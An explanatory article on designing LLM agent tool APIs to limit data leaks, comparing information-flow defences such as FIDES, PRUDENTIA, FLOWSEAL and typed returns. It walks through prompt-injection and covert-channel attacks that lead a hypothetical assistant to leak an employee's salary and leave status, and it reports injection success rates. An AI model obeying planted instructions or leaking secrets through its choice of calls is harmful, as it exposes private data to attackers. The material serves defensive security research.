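# Designing tool APIs for LLM agents to limit side-channel leaks

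## Tools, observers and side channels

A large language model (LLM) produces text. An LLM agent is a program that lets such a model act, for example by looking up records, searching the web, sending messages or editing files. The agent acts by calling tools, which are software functions that developers expose to the model. A tool's API is its declared interface, which consists of its name, arguments, return values, errors and effects. Agents often handle private data, and a tool call can reveal some of it even when nobody sends the data anywhere. For example, a website operator who sees which page an agent opened can sometimes work out why, and an error message can confirm that a record exists. Security researchers call such routes side channels, and how much they leak depends a good deal on how the tool's designer writes its API.

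### The agent loop

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tool-calling cycle. The program sends the model the conversation so far and a description of every available tool and its parameters. The model generates either a reply to the user or a structured request to call a tool, typically in JSON. If it requests a call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model replies to the user.

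The model can reach a database or mailbox only by writing requests, which the program may reject. A rule in the program or the tool can therefore hold even when the model misbehaves. But whatever a tool returns enters the model's context, the text from which it generates its next output, and may influence every later call.

A hypothetical company assistant has three tools. The first, `get_staff_record`, takes an employee's name and returns fields from the personnel database. The second, `search_web`, takes a query, lists results and opens pages. The third, `send_email`, takes a recipient and a message. Managers use the assistant to plan cover for absent colleagues, draft letters about pay and check the rules on leave. An attacker outside the company wants two facts about one employee, Mara Lindt: her salary, which is 84,000, and her leave status. The attacker has no account on the company's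 systems but can publish web pages that the assistant may come across.

Every part of these interfaces can carry information about Lindt, most obviously the arguments. A web search for "parental leave pay on a salary of 84,000" reveals both the salary and the interest in parental leave to the search company. A return value may hold more fields than the task needs, and even a yes or no narrows the possibilities. Errors matter more than in most software because the model has to read them to recover. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* specification (2026) separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a value out of range. Client programs should pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself. The specification's sample error, about a travel date in the past, also includes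 the current date, which the caller had not asked for. Adding unrequested details is harmless here but may reveal private information in a personnel tool.

Side effects are easiest to see in the notation of Costa and colleagues, who model a tool *f* as a function

*f* : D × str\* → D × str

A tool takes the current contents of a datastore (D) and a list of text arguments (str\*), and produces new contents and a text result. The change in contents is the side effect. For example, an email arrives in an inbox, a website's visitor count goes up, or a personnel record gains a new "last viewed" entry. Someone who never saw the result may see this change. This model omits how long a call takes, but if a lookup runs longer when an employee has a leave file, anyone who can time the call can learn that the file exists.

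### Prompt injection and direct exfiltration

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of every tool result as one sequence of tokens. It follows instructions in that text, and Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in data that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. Suppose the attacker publishes a page on employment law that tells AI assistants to look up Mara Lindt and email her salary to an outside address. If a manager asks about employment law and the agent's search returns that page, the model may comply.

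Willison's trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The company assistant has all three, and would still have them without `send_email`, because a search query also sends a message to an outsider.

Recent models resist most such attacks, though none has resisted all of them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack had to trigger a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the reply to the user. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these. The researchers treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants could read more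 of the conversation than a real attacker usually can. But these are rates per attempt, and successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. At 0.5%, an attacker who can keep trying should expect to succeed about once in 200 tries. Tool designers are probably wise to assume that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions.

When the hijacked assistant emails the figure 84,000 to the attacker, the data itself leaves the company, which is called direct exfiltration. Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) measured it in *Whispers in the Machine*. They hid a secret string, for instance "The secret key is 1337", in one of four tools (email, notes, calendar and cloud storage), told the agent to keep it confidential, and planted malicious text in the same tool or another. They tested ten agents, running on open models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, against 14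 kinds of attack in 20 arrangements of tools. All ten leaked, and the defences the researchers added cut the attacks' success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.7 but didn't stop any agent from leaking.

Llama 3.1 70B revealed a secret in 22.4% of attacks when the secret was in its own instructions and it had no tools, and in 63.0% when the secret was behind a single tool. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate rose less, from 14.6% to 20.3%. Both models are now old and these rates are out of date. Two models are also too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that how often a model leaks secrets in conversation is a poor guide to how often it leaks them when using tools.

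Evertz and colleagues needed an unambiguous test, so they counted a leak only if the exact secret string appeared in a message that the attacker could see. They describe this as a conservative lower bound. It is very conservative for side channels, because the test would record no leak if an assistant revealed Lindt's leave status through its choice of which web page to open.

### Side channels and covert channels

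Suppose the company installs a filter that keeps Lindt's salary and any mention of her leave out of all outgoing messages. Lindt is due to speak at a conference whose website the attacker runs. The site has separate links for speakers who will attend, are on holiday, are on sick leave or are on parental leave. A manager asks the assistant to sort out Lindt's slot, so it reads her record and opens the link for parental leave. The assistant has followed no malicious instruction and sent nothing the filter would catch, but the attacker reads in the server log which link it opened and learns that Lindt is on parental leave.

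A side channel is a route by which someone can infer private data from a system's behaviour, even though nobody sends the data itself. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, ties the term to non-functional characteristics of a program, such as its running time or memory use, and to indirect effects of the hardware, such as power consumption. For agents, the term also has to cover functional behaviour, because an assistant can reveal private data by doing its job, such as opening the right link.

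A covert channel is a similar route that a sender uses on purpose, whereas a side channel leaks information as a by-product of how the system works (Szefer, 2018, *Survey of Microarchitectural Side and Covert Channels, Attacks, and Defenses*). NIST's glossary likewise defines a covert channel as one between two cooperating entities. If the conference site contains hidden instructions for the assistant to fetch a certain picture whenever Lindt earns more than 80,000, the assistant becomes the sender in a covert channel.

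Papers do not use "covert channel" and "side channel" consistently. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studies websites that profile agents by offering them carefully chosen links, and calls the result a "behavioral covert channel". But the agents pick links because they suit the task, so by Szefer's test these are side channels that an attacker has deliberately made more informative. The difference matters in practice because a detector of planted instructions can look for the hidden orders an attacker uses to set up a covert channel, but may find nothing on a page of honest-looking links.

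Lampson (1973) introduced the term "covert channel" in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, which asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it would not pass the data to the program's owner. Controlling files and messages was not enough, because the program could encode data in the bill, a copy of which its owner must receive. It could also vary its load on the machine so that another program running alongside could detect the changes in performance. Lampson reserved the word "covert" for channels like the load on the machine, "those not intended for information transfer at all", and classed the bill as a legitimate channel open to misuse. Later writers have drawn the boundaries differently. Noise is no real protection, because a suitable code will get the message through, slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

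Lampson's full remedy was to let the customer determine everything the program feeds into such a channel. The customer would compute the bill from published prices, and the operating system would slow the program down or add spurious disk accesses until its load matched what the customer had specified. Lampson conceded that this could use a lot of resources. A strict format for bills would by itself cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and a customer willing to accept some leakage could just limit the channel's capacity. Much of what a tool designer can do for privacy similarly limits leaks without eliminating them.

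### Two routes, and who is watching

An outside attacker observes the agent's effects directly at the conference website. Information can leak this way even if the assistant is entirely honest, because the attacker only needs to see those effects.

Private data can also leak by relay. Suppose `get_staff_record` refuses to show salaries to the assistant, but words its refusal differently for employees who earn more than 80,000. An outsider never sees the refusal, but a manipulated assistant can pass on what it learned from the wording in a later email or search, perhaps only by choosing between two greetings. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes internal exposure, the private items that the agent selects and uses, from external leakage, the items that an attacker can recover from what is visible outside. Relay needs both, so a designer can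 interrupt it by making the staff tool reveal less to the agent or by giving the agent less room to signal through outgoing tools. When an outsider observes a tool's effects directly, the designer can only change what is visible. Taint tracking, which labels secret data and follows it through a computation, is much better at catching a copied salary than an implicit flow, where the agent's choice of action reveals the fact.

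What leaks also depends on who is looking. *Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) lists five classes of observer for tool calls, and Liang and colleagues add the operator of a single website. The list below applies these to the company assistant.

| Observer | In the example | What they can typically see |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The web search company | The tool, the customer's account, arguments, times and sizes |
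| Website operator | The attacker, at the conference site | Which of the site's pages the assistant requests, how often, in what order and when; nothing that goes to other sites |
| Network operator | An internet provider | Destination, timing, sizes and retries; encryption hides the arguments |
| Co-tenant | Another customer of the same search service | Traces of shared use, such as cached results, queueing delays and used-up rate limits |
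| Log reader | A contractor with access to the agent's own logs | The full trace of calls |
| Auditor | A compliance officer | Whatever the agent program records |

An observer learns something about Lindt's record only if a different record would have changed the view in that row. The interface can affect this in unexpected ways. MCP lets a tool's developer mark a parameter to be copied into a header of the web request, so that load balancers and proxies can route the call without parsing its body. Those intermediaries can then read the value, and the specification warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data. The address of a request can also reveal information. Mohammadi and colleagues observe that a request to a document collection on staff leave, for example, discloses the topic even if the query is empty. If a company moves leave records to their own server, perhaps for sound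 reasons of access control, the network operator can see which of the assistant's lookups concern leave.

The table omits the company that hosts the model, although that company receives the whole conversation, including staff records. Costa et al. and Mohammadi et al. both trust the model in their analyses. A tool API can do little to limit what the host sees except return less data.

### Capacity in bits

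The capacity of a channel is the most information it can carry, in bits. One bit is enough to answer a question with two equally likely answers, and a choice among *k* outcomes carries at most log₂ *k* bits. The conference site has four links, so the assistant's choice carries up to log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to distinguish four leave statuses. If pay at the company runs from 40,000 to 168,000, an attacker who wants to place a salary within a band 1,000 wide needs 7 bits, because there are 128 possible bands. Four well-designed choices among the four links could carry 8 bits, which is enough to identify the band.

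These figures are upper limits. An observer who can already guess the answer learns less on average from one look. If 85% of staff are at work on a given day and 5% are on each kind of leave, the expected gain from seeing the link is about 0.85 bits. That average is a poor measure of harm, because an observer who sees the parental-leave link still learns Lindt's status exactly. Errors in reading the signal also reduce how much the observer learns, and the web actions that Liang and colleagues tested fall short of their theoretical capacities by very different margins.

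Total leakage also depends on the number of calls. One-bit replies can leak up to a hundred bits over a hundred calls if each answers a new question. Huang and colleagues therefore count leakage over an entire set of attack queries, and count an item that leaks twice only once. The US government's catalogue of security controls has for years included a similar exercise, reproduced by CSF Tools in *SC-31*, in which developers identify possible covert channels in a system and estimate their maximum bandwidth. The control is not in the catalogue's low, moderate or high baselines, so an organisation has to choose to apply it.

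## Why tracking data flow misses some leaks

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, uses taint tracking to label everything an agent reads, and checks the labels before every consequential tool call. It can still miss a leak in which the agent copies no data but decides whether to contact someone based on what a staff record contains.

### Labels and the check before each call

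FIDES gives each piece of data a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it, and an integrity label, which marks its source as trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Mara Lindt's record is trusted because it comes from the company's own database, but only a few people may read it. A web page is untrusted because anyone may have written it, and its confidentiality label lets everyone read it.

Each tool attaches the labels to its result in a metadata field. The tool's developer can label the whole result or each of its fields separately. If `get_staff_record` puts one label on the entire record, Lindt's office phone number gets the same confidentiality label as her salary.

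When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result takes the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. Anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers that both labels allow. If the manager and payroll may read Lindt's salary, and the manager and HR may read her leave status, then only the manager may read a sentence containing both:

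{manager, payroll} ⊔ {manager, HR} = {manager}

Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976) arranges security classes in a lattice, an ordered structure in which any two classes have a join, and uses it to describe existing systems that restrict information flow.

Language models make this kind of tracking coarse. It is hard to tell which parts of its context a model used for a given output, so FIDES labels the output with the join of the labels of everything in the context. A single web page in the context makes all later output count as untrusted, and a single staff record makes it count as confidential.

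Before a consequential call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy for that tool. The model has no say in the result. There are two basic policies:

- **Trusted action.** The call may go ahead only if the model chose it in a trusted context.
- **Permitted flow.** The call may send data only to people whom the data's label lists as readers.

Suppose the model obeys the attacker's page on employment law and tries to email Lindt's salary to the attacker. Even if the model doesn't notice the attack, the first policy blocks the email because the page has made the context untrusted, and the second blocks it because the attacker is not an authorised reader.

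Costa et al. required email calls to satisfy only one of the two policies, because people sometimes want to send confidential data to an outsider. If nothing untrusted has entered the context, FIDES treats the request as intentional.

### Hiding results from the planner

With labels and checks alone, an agent that opened a web page could do little afterwards. FIDES avoids this with an idea from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, stores the text in variables and gives the privileged model only the variables' names.

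Say a manager asks the assistant to summarise a government page on parental leave pay and email the summary to a colleague in HR. In FIDES this takes three steps:

1. The planner, which is the privileged part of the agent, calls `search_web`. FIDES stores the text of the page in a variable, `#page`, and shows the planning model only that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `#page`. FIDES stores the answer in `#summary` and labels it untrusted.
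3. The planner calls `send_email` with the colleague's address and `#summary`. FIDES replaces the name with the text as it makes the call.

The third call passes the trusted-action policy because no untrusted text influenced the decision to make it. A malicious page could still spoil the summary, for example by telling the quarantined model to leave it blank, but the page could not change the recipient or trigger a second email.

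Willison thought the design "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build and because one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. FIDES relaxes the design in two ways. It hides a value only if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive, so the planner still sees harmless results. It also lets the planner open a variable, and the context then takes on that variable's label. If the planner needs only a yes or no, it can have the quarantined model reduce the text to that first, and a policy can accept the answer because it carries only one bit in FIDES's ranking of return types.

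### A leak with no copied secret

Suppose the manager tells the assistant, "If Mara Lindt is on leave, send the staffing agency its standard enquiry." The agency publishes the wording of this enquiry on its website: "Please send us your current rates for temporary staff."

1. The assistant fetches the wording. It is public but untrusted, so FIDES stores it in `#enquiry`.
2. The assistant calls `get_staff_record` and reads Lindt's leave status. The context is now confidential, but still trusted.
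3. If Lindt is on leave, the assistant calls `send_email` with the agency's address and `#enquiry`. If she is at work, it stops.

The email satisfies both policies as Costa and colleagues implemented them. Its text is public, so the agency may read it, and the planner's context was trusted when it chose to send the email. But if the agency knows that the company asks for rates only when Lindt is away, it can infer from the email that she is on leave. This is an implicit flow, in which information leaks through whether the assistant made the call.

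The channel carries at most 1 bit, and about 0.61 bits on average if 15% of staff are on leave. The manager could easily make the leak worse by naming a different agency for each kind of leave, because the assistant's choice would then reveal Lindt's exact status.

FIDES catches some implicit flows, more or less by accident. If the model had written the enquiry itself, the text would have inherited the context's confidential label, and the permitted-flow policy would have blocked the call even though the text contained nothing about Lindt. Under the looser rule for email, the call would still have gone through because the context was trusted.

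### Two guarantees

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this gap. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker in this respect than non-interference, the classic guarantee that Goguen and Meseguer set out in 1982.

Let the datastore *d* include both the staff database and the agency's inbox. Write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two datastores look the same to the observer, so that they differ only in secrets. Let *run*(*d*) be the datastore after the agent has finished its task, having started from *d*. Non-interference requires that

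for all *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂: *run*(*d*₁) ≈ *run*(*d*₂).

In words, changing a secret must not change anything the observer can see. The enquiry fails this test. Suppose Lindt is on leave in *d*₁ and at work in *d*₂. The agency receives an email only in the first run.

Explicit secrecy fixes the agent's actions before it changes the secret. Let *g* be the exact sequence of changes that the agent makes when it starts from *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

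for all *d*₂ ≈ *d*₁: *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

In the example, *g* is "put the standard enquiry in the agency's inbox". *g* produces the same inbox from either datastore, so the assistant satisfies the definition. The definition doesn't test whether the agent would have acted differently if Lindt had been at work. It also doesn't cover timing or the size of network packets.

*Explicit Secrecy*, a 2016 paper by Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, defines explicit secrecy in an attempt to specify what taint tracking guarantees. It shows that neither explicit secrecy nor non-interference implies the other. For example, an assistant might look up Lindt's remaining days of leave, which are secret. If the number is 0, it emails the field's contents to an outsider, and otherwise it emails a 0 that it typed itself. The outsider always receives a 0 and learns nothing, so non-interference holds. Explicit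 secrecy fails because one branch copies a secret field. Taint tracking can therefore block harmless messages as well as miss harmful ones.

Costa et al. settle for the weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, because they judge non-interference "too restrictive". Enforcing non-interference would essentially mean that once the agent had called any tool that might read secrets, it could not call any tool with effects that outsiders might see. After looking up Lindt's record, the company assistant could no longer search the web or email a supplier, even about something unrelated. Costa et al. also cite web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy tracker for Android phones, as precedents for settling for explicit secrecy.

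Schoepe and colleagues warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky with malicious code, whose author can choose which flows to exploit. An agent under prompt injection resembles malicious code. FIDES addresses this with integrity labels, which stop untrusted text from steering the calls it checks, so an attacker would struggle to plant the rule "email the agency if Lindt is on leave". The labels do not help when the rule comes from an honest manager, and they protect only tools that the developer has classed as consequential. If the developer treats `search_web` as a harmless read, FIDES does not check calls to it.

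Schoepe and colleagues show that, in a simple programming language, a program that satisfies explicit secrecy can still leak the outcomes of its branches, but nothing more. By analogy, a tool designer can get a rough upper limit on the leak by counting the agent's visible decisions that depend on secrets.

*We are Family*, by Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, proposes a framework for ordinary programs that ranges from tracking only data to also tracking every branch. Tracking more branches misses fewer leaks but blocks more programs. An agent's branches are harder to track because they occur inside a model.

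### Tasks that depend on the data

Preventing the planner from seeing any results would keep it from revealing Lindt's leave status through its choice of calls, but the agent would then be unable to do many of the jobs people want from it.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls, with one fixed final response, solves it whatever the datastore contains. In symbols, let *S*(*d*) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the datastore is *d*. The task is data-independent if

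⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅,

where the intersection runs over every datastore the agent might face. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

The task "Email Lindt's leave record to HR" is data-independent because the same two calls are right whatever the record contains. The assistant fetches the record into a variable, then passes the variable to `send_email`. The task stays data-independent if the record is summarised first, because a quarantined model can write the summary into another variable. "Contact the agency if Lindt is on leave" is data-dependent because the right sequence of calls includes an email only when she is on leave.

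A planner that sees only variable names receives the same input in both cases. If it is deterministic, it makes the same calls in both, so its calls must be wrong in one of them. Guessing may sometimes produce the right calls, but it can't make the planner reliable while the results are hidden.

Implicit flows are hard to eliminate. If the right call depends on a secret and an outsider can see the call, doing the task correctly reveals something about the secret. Better tracking can't remove that leak. The only options are to change the task, change what the outsider sees, or accept the leak. Data-dependent tasks don't have this problem when the deciding fact is public or the call stays inside the company.

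Costa and colleagues classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's work in four settings and plants malicious instructions in the data. Data-dependent tasks made up 5% of the office workspace tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. These shares presumably depend a lot on who wrote the benchmark, but they suggest that a planner with no access to the data would be much more useful in some jobs than others.

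### What FIDES achieved in 2025

In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, prompt injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without policy checks. With FIDES's checks switched off, 21 still succeeded against it because the planner could open variables and read their contents. None succeeded with the checks on. The basic agent also stopped every attack once it had the same labels and checks, so the variables mainly make the agent more useful.

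The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed across the four settings, with no attack under way.

| Agent | Policy checks | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3 | 84.0 |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6 | 77.6 |
| Basic | On | 41.9 | 44.4 |
| FIDES | On | 50.0 | 60.8 |

With the checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's using GPT-4o, and 16 points higher using o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Costa and colleagues report that hiding results, with checks off, lowered the completion rate by 6.3 points, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o, which often mishandled the variables, the drop was 23.7 points. A company choosing between an unprotected agent and full FIDES faces a larger gap of about 23 points with o1 and 34 with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues call the loss of utility modest, which seems to understate it.

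The security result is strong for the attacks it covers, but the labels were based on those same attacks. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields future attacks will use.

AgentDojo counts an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's planted goal, but doesn't measure what an observer could infer from the calls the agent makes while doing its job. A system with no successful injections could therefore still have many implicit flows. The experiments also hid results only if they were untrusted, so a trusted staff record would have gone straight into the planner's context even if it was confidential.

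### What changed in 2026

The loss of usefulness has since shrunk a great deal. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an agent called PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. Its model can see the labels and policies, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. The agent can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data, which relabels the data as trusted. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls.

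Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to agents like FIDES. A company would often make an unprotected agent ask a person before any consequential action, while an agent with labels needs to ask only when a call fails its check. So they measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent finished with no approvals. With GPT-5, the basic agent finished 35.1%, FIDES 57.1% and PRUDENTIA 72.7%. The basic agent reached 72.3% with unlimited approvals, so on this benchmark PRUDENTIA did about as well without approvals as the basic agent did with them.

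The gain depends on the model. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA did worse than FIDES (42.5% against 50.3%) and cost about four to ten times as much per task as a basic agent with labels and checks. Kolluri and colleagues had not yet tried to reduce the cost.

PRUDENTIA does nothing about implicit flows, because it keeps FIDES's enforcement unchanged. It may also remove a chance to notice them. An agent that asks before every email would have shown the manager the enquiry to the staffing agency, whereas PRUDENTIA would send it without asking because the email passes the check. However, a manager who had just asked for the email would probably have approved it anyway.

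Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) come closer to the problem in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. One of their attacks extracts secrets by omission. If the company assistant could also edit shared documents, an attacker could send it a page with four lines, each giving a different leave status for Lindt, and ask it to delete the ones that are out of date. The assistant would write nothing confidential, but the remaining line would reveal Lindt's leave status.

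This attack recovered 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose only defence was a detailed set of privacy rules in its prompt. Shim and colleagues' own system, FLOWSEAL, cut that to 2.3%. It intercepts every call that writes or shares data. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model checks the proposed output against the protected records to see whether it reveals, confirms or denies anything in them. This catches a selective deletion that a search for copied text would miss.

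FLOWSEAL handles the implicit flows that leave a trace in what the agent writes. Its guarantee is weaker than FIDES's because it depends on a model's judgement. It is also cautious. In tests where the person concerned was willing to consent, agents using FLOWSEAL disclosed only 32.7% of the records they should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences tested. Shim and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents asking for consent less often.

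They did not test FIDES. They also wrongly say that the language model enforces its policy, when ordinary code makes the check. Their results against prompt-based defences are therefore weak evidence of how FIDES would perform.

FLOWSEAL would probably miss the enquiry to the staffing agency. The checking model would receive Lindt's record and a request for current rates, but not the manager's instruction that connects them. If Lindt were at work, there would be no message to check. FLOWSEAL also allows calls that only read data without checking what they reveal, and Shim and colleagues leave network traffic analysis out of scope. If the company classed `search_web` as a reading tool, the assistant could still open the parental-leave link on the attacker's conference site.

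## Restricting what a tool returns

Restricting what a tool returns limits implicit flows as well as direct copying, because an agent cannot reveal a fact it never learned. If `get_staff_record` returns nothing about Mara Lindt's leave, the assistant cannot give away her leave status through the link it opens, the email it sends or anything else it does.

*L3M* (2026), which describes a runtime for self-improving agents, derives this from a rule of information theory called the data-processing inequality. A secret can affect the agent's outputs only by way of its state, meaning its context and memory, so

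I(secret; output) ≤ I(secret; state) ≤ amount of secret data that entered the state.

*I* stands for mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The bound fails if the assistant can learn the secret from a source other than the tool. For example, a manager who writes "Lindt is on parental leave, so please find cover" tells the assistant Lindt's status, however little the staff tool returns.

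### From no result to free text

The table lists six designs for a return value, roughly from narrow to wide.

| Return value | Example | Most the model can learn from one call |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The program shows Lindt's record to the manager but not to the model | 0 bits |
| Yes or no | Is Lindt at work today? | 1 bit |
| Fixed list of options | At work, on holiday, on sick leave or on parental leave | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
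| Bounded number | Days of holiday left, from 0 to 30 | log₂ 31 ≈ 5 bits |
| Opaque reference | The name `#letter`, which stands for a letter about Lindt's pay | 0 bits from the name itself |
| Free text | Lindt's whole record | No fixed limit |

A designer can find the limit on how much a tool's reply can leak by counting the possible replies. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) makes the same point about a model's own messages. Nobody can usefully analyse the distribution of a model's outputs, but a fixed program can restrict them to a known set, and the size of that set gives the channel's capacity.

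A tool can return nothing to the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) calls this the action-selector pattern, one of six designs it proposes. The model translates a request into one of several predefined actions and never receives the result. For example, a customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. The actions can also have blanks for the model to fill in, as in a prepared database query. Text in the results cannot hijack such an agent, and the agent cannot leak the results. But it cannot do anything that depends on them, such as contacting the staffing agency only if Lindt is away.

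For some tasks, a tool only needs to return yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that finds this month's invoices among many files and sends them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can at most get itself counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also do by supplying a real one.

If a tool picks its answer from a list, the list has to be fixed before the agent runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which defines a small programming language for agents, lets a program mark an untrusted value as trusted only if it appears on a list of *n* values in the program's text. Each release then carries at most log₂ *n* bits, although the paper leaves a formal proof to future work. The limit would not hold if the program received the list at run time. *L3M* adds that the options must make sense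 to the recipient without the secret. If a tool built a menu from Lindt's record, with the options "84,000" and "none of these", the menu would give away her salary whichever option the tool picked.

Opaque references are hard to place in this order because, like FIDES's variables, they give the model very little information but can give whoever receives their contents as much as free text could. A tool that returns references therefore still needs label checks, like those in FIDES, to restrict where their contents can go.

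Common agent software already supports narrow returns. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends using fixed lists and schemas to constrain what flows from one step of an agent to the next. A Model Context Protocol proposal removes the requirement that a tool's structured result be an object with named fields, so a tool could declare and return a bare `true` or `42`.

### Types as part of the label

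FIDES can build this ordering into its labels. Costa and colleagues rank return types by how much information they can carry:

bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A Boolean (bool) is a yes or no, an enum is one value from a fixed list, and a string is free text. FIDES adds the type to the confidentiality and integrity labels, and keeps the wider type when it combines two pieces of data.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries the quarantined model for a Boolean, which FIDES labels as untrusted, public and of type bool. A policy for the calendar tool can allow a decision based on an untrusted Boolean but block one based on an untrusted string. The date and participants can stay in a variable that the planner never reads.

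A policy could release secrets in the same way. For example, it might let a supplier learn whether Lindt is at work but block any sentence written from her record. Costa and colleagues did not test these typed answers. They left out constrained decoding, which forces a model's output to fit a declared type, because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it.

### Blocking instructions and protecting secrets

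A narrow return type can stop a tool's result from carrying an injected instruction and can limit how much secret data gets out, but a design can easily achieve one without the other.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) restricts what a quarantined model can pass to the agent that takes actions. The data must be integers, decimal numbers, Booleans or choices from a fixed list, none of which can contain an injected command. An integer can still reveal private data, such as Lindt's exact salary of 84,000.

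An unbounded integer can carry any secret, because a program can encode a whole staff record as one long integer and decode it later. An integer therefore needs a minimum and a maximum to protect secrets. Public free text, such as a web page on employment law, contains nothing secret about the staff, but it can carry an injection.

The size of a returned value also matters somewhat for injections. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of arrays (lists of values) to prevent what they call decoding attacks, presumably because a long list of numbers could encode a command that the model might decode. A very long integer might also encode one.

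### Three agents with typed returns

Jacob and colleagues built three agents on this principle and compared each with an ordinary version.

The shopping agent buys products on a simulated website where anyone can post a review. For each review, the quarantined model returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The agent uses the median of each score and the number of reviews.

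The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of suggested times, each from a fixed set of slots. It also stores a description of the meeting in an opaque variable. The agent compares the times with the user's calendar, then books the meeting or proposes other times.

The bug-fixing agent repairs software from public bug reports. The quarantined model returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty levels, and a list of suspicious code regions. Each region consists of a file number, a first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "test region that likely covers the buggy behavior". A planning model receives only these typed values and writes three repair plans. A judging model, which may read the bug report, picks a plan but returns only its number. The agent then works from the chosen plan and the typed values.

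| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, ordinary (%) | Tasks completed, typed (%) | Attack success, ordinary (%) | Attack success, typed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8 | 22.4 | 31.7 | 0 |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0 | 91.0 | 63.0 | 0 |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, because no attacker's text reached the agents that acted. The gains in shopping and calendar work are probably noise, since they amount to three more shopping requests out of 500 and one more meeting out of 100.

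The defence lowered the success rate on bug fixing by 23.3 percentage points to 45.0%, a loss of 42 of the 180 bugs. Jacob et al. attribute this to the benchmark's use of real bug reports, whose wording matters a great deal for the repair. From the typed values, the agent can learn that lines 40 to 52 of a file contain an incorrect default value, but not what the default should be. A star rating sums up a review fairly well, and a time slot sums up most of an email about scheduling, but no short list of categories can describe what a program should do. Jacob et al. still consider 45.0% substantial and compare it with the 48.0% that Claude Sonnet 3.7 achieved on the same benchmark without a defence. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a much older model, so the defence cancelled out much of the improvement in models since then.

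They also found schemas hard to design. The one for bug fixing took "considerable testing" on a separate set of 52 bugs. Their approach also does not stop false answers that have the right type, so a deliberately misleading bug report could still send the agent to the wrong file.

In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) studied such false answers in web browsing. Their system hides the untrusted parts of a page, such as comments, and lets the agent ask a quarantined model typed questions about them. An attacker who controls a comment might change the answer to "Is this issue marked as critical?" from no to yes. They call the more serious case selection hijacking, where the agent has to choose one of several items and a false answer makes it act on the attacker's. They suggest asking about all the candidates in parallel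 and treating more than one match as a sign of tampering. To protect averages, they ask about each review separately, so a malicious review can distort only its own score.

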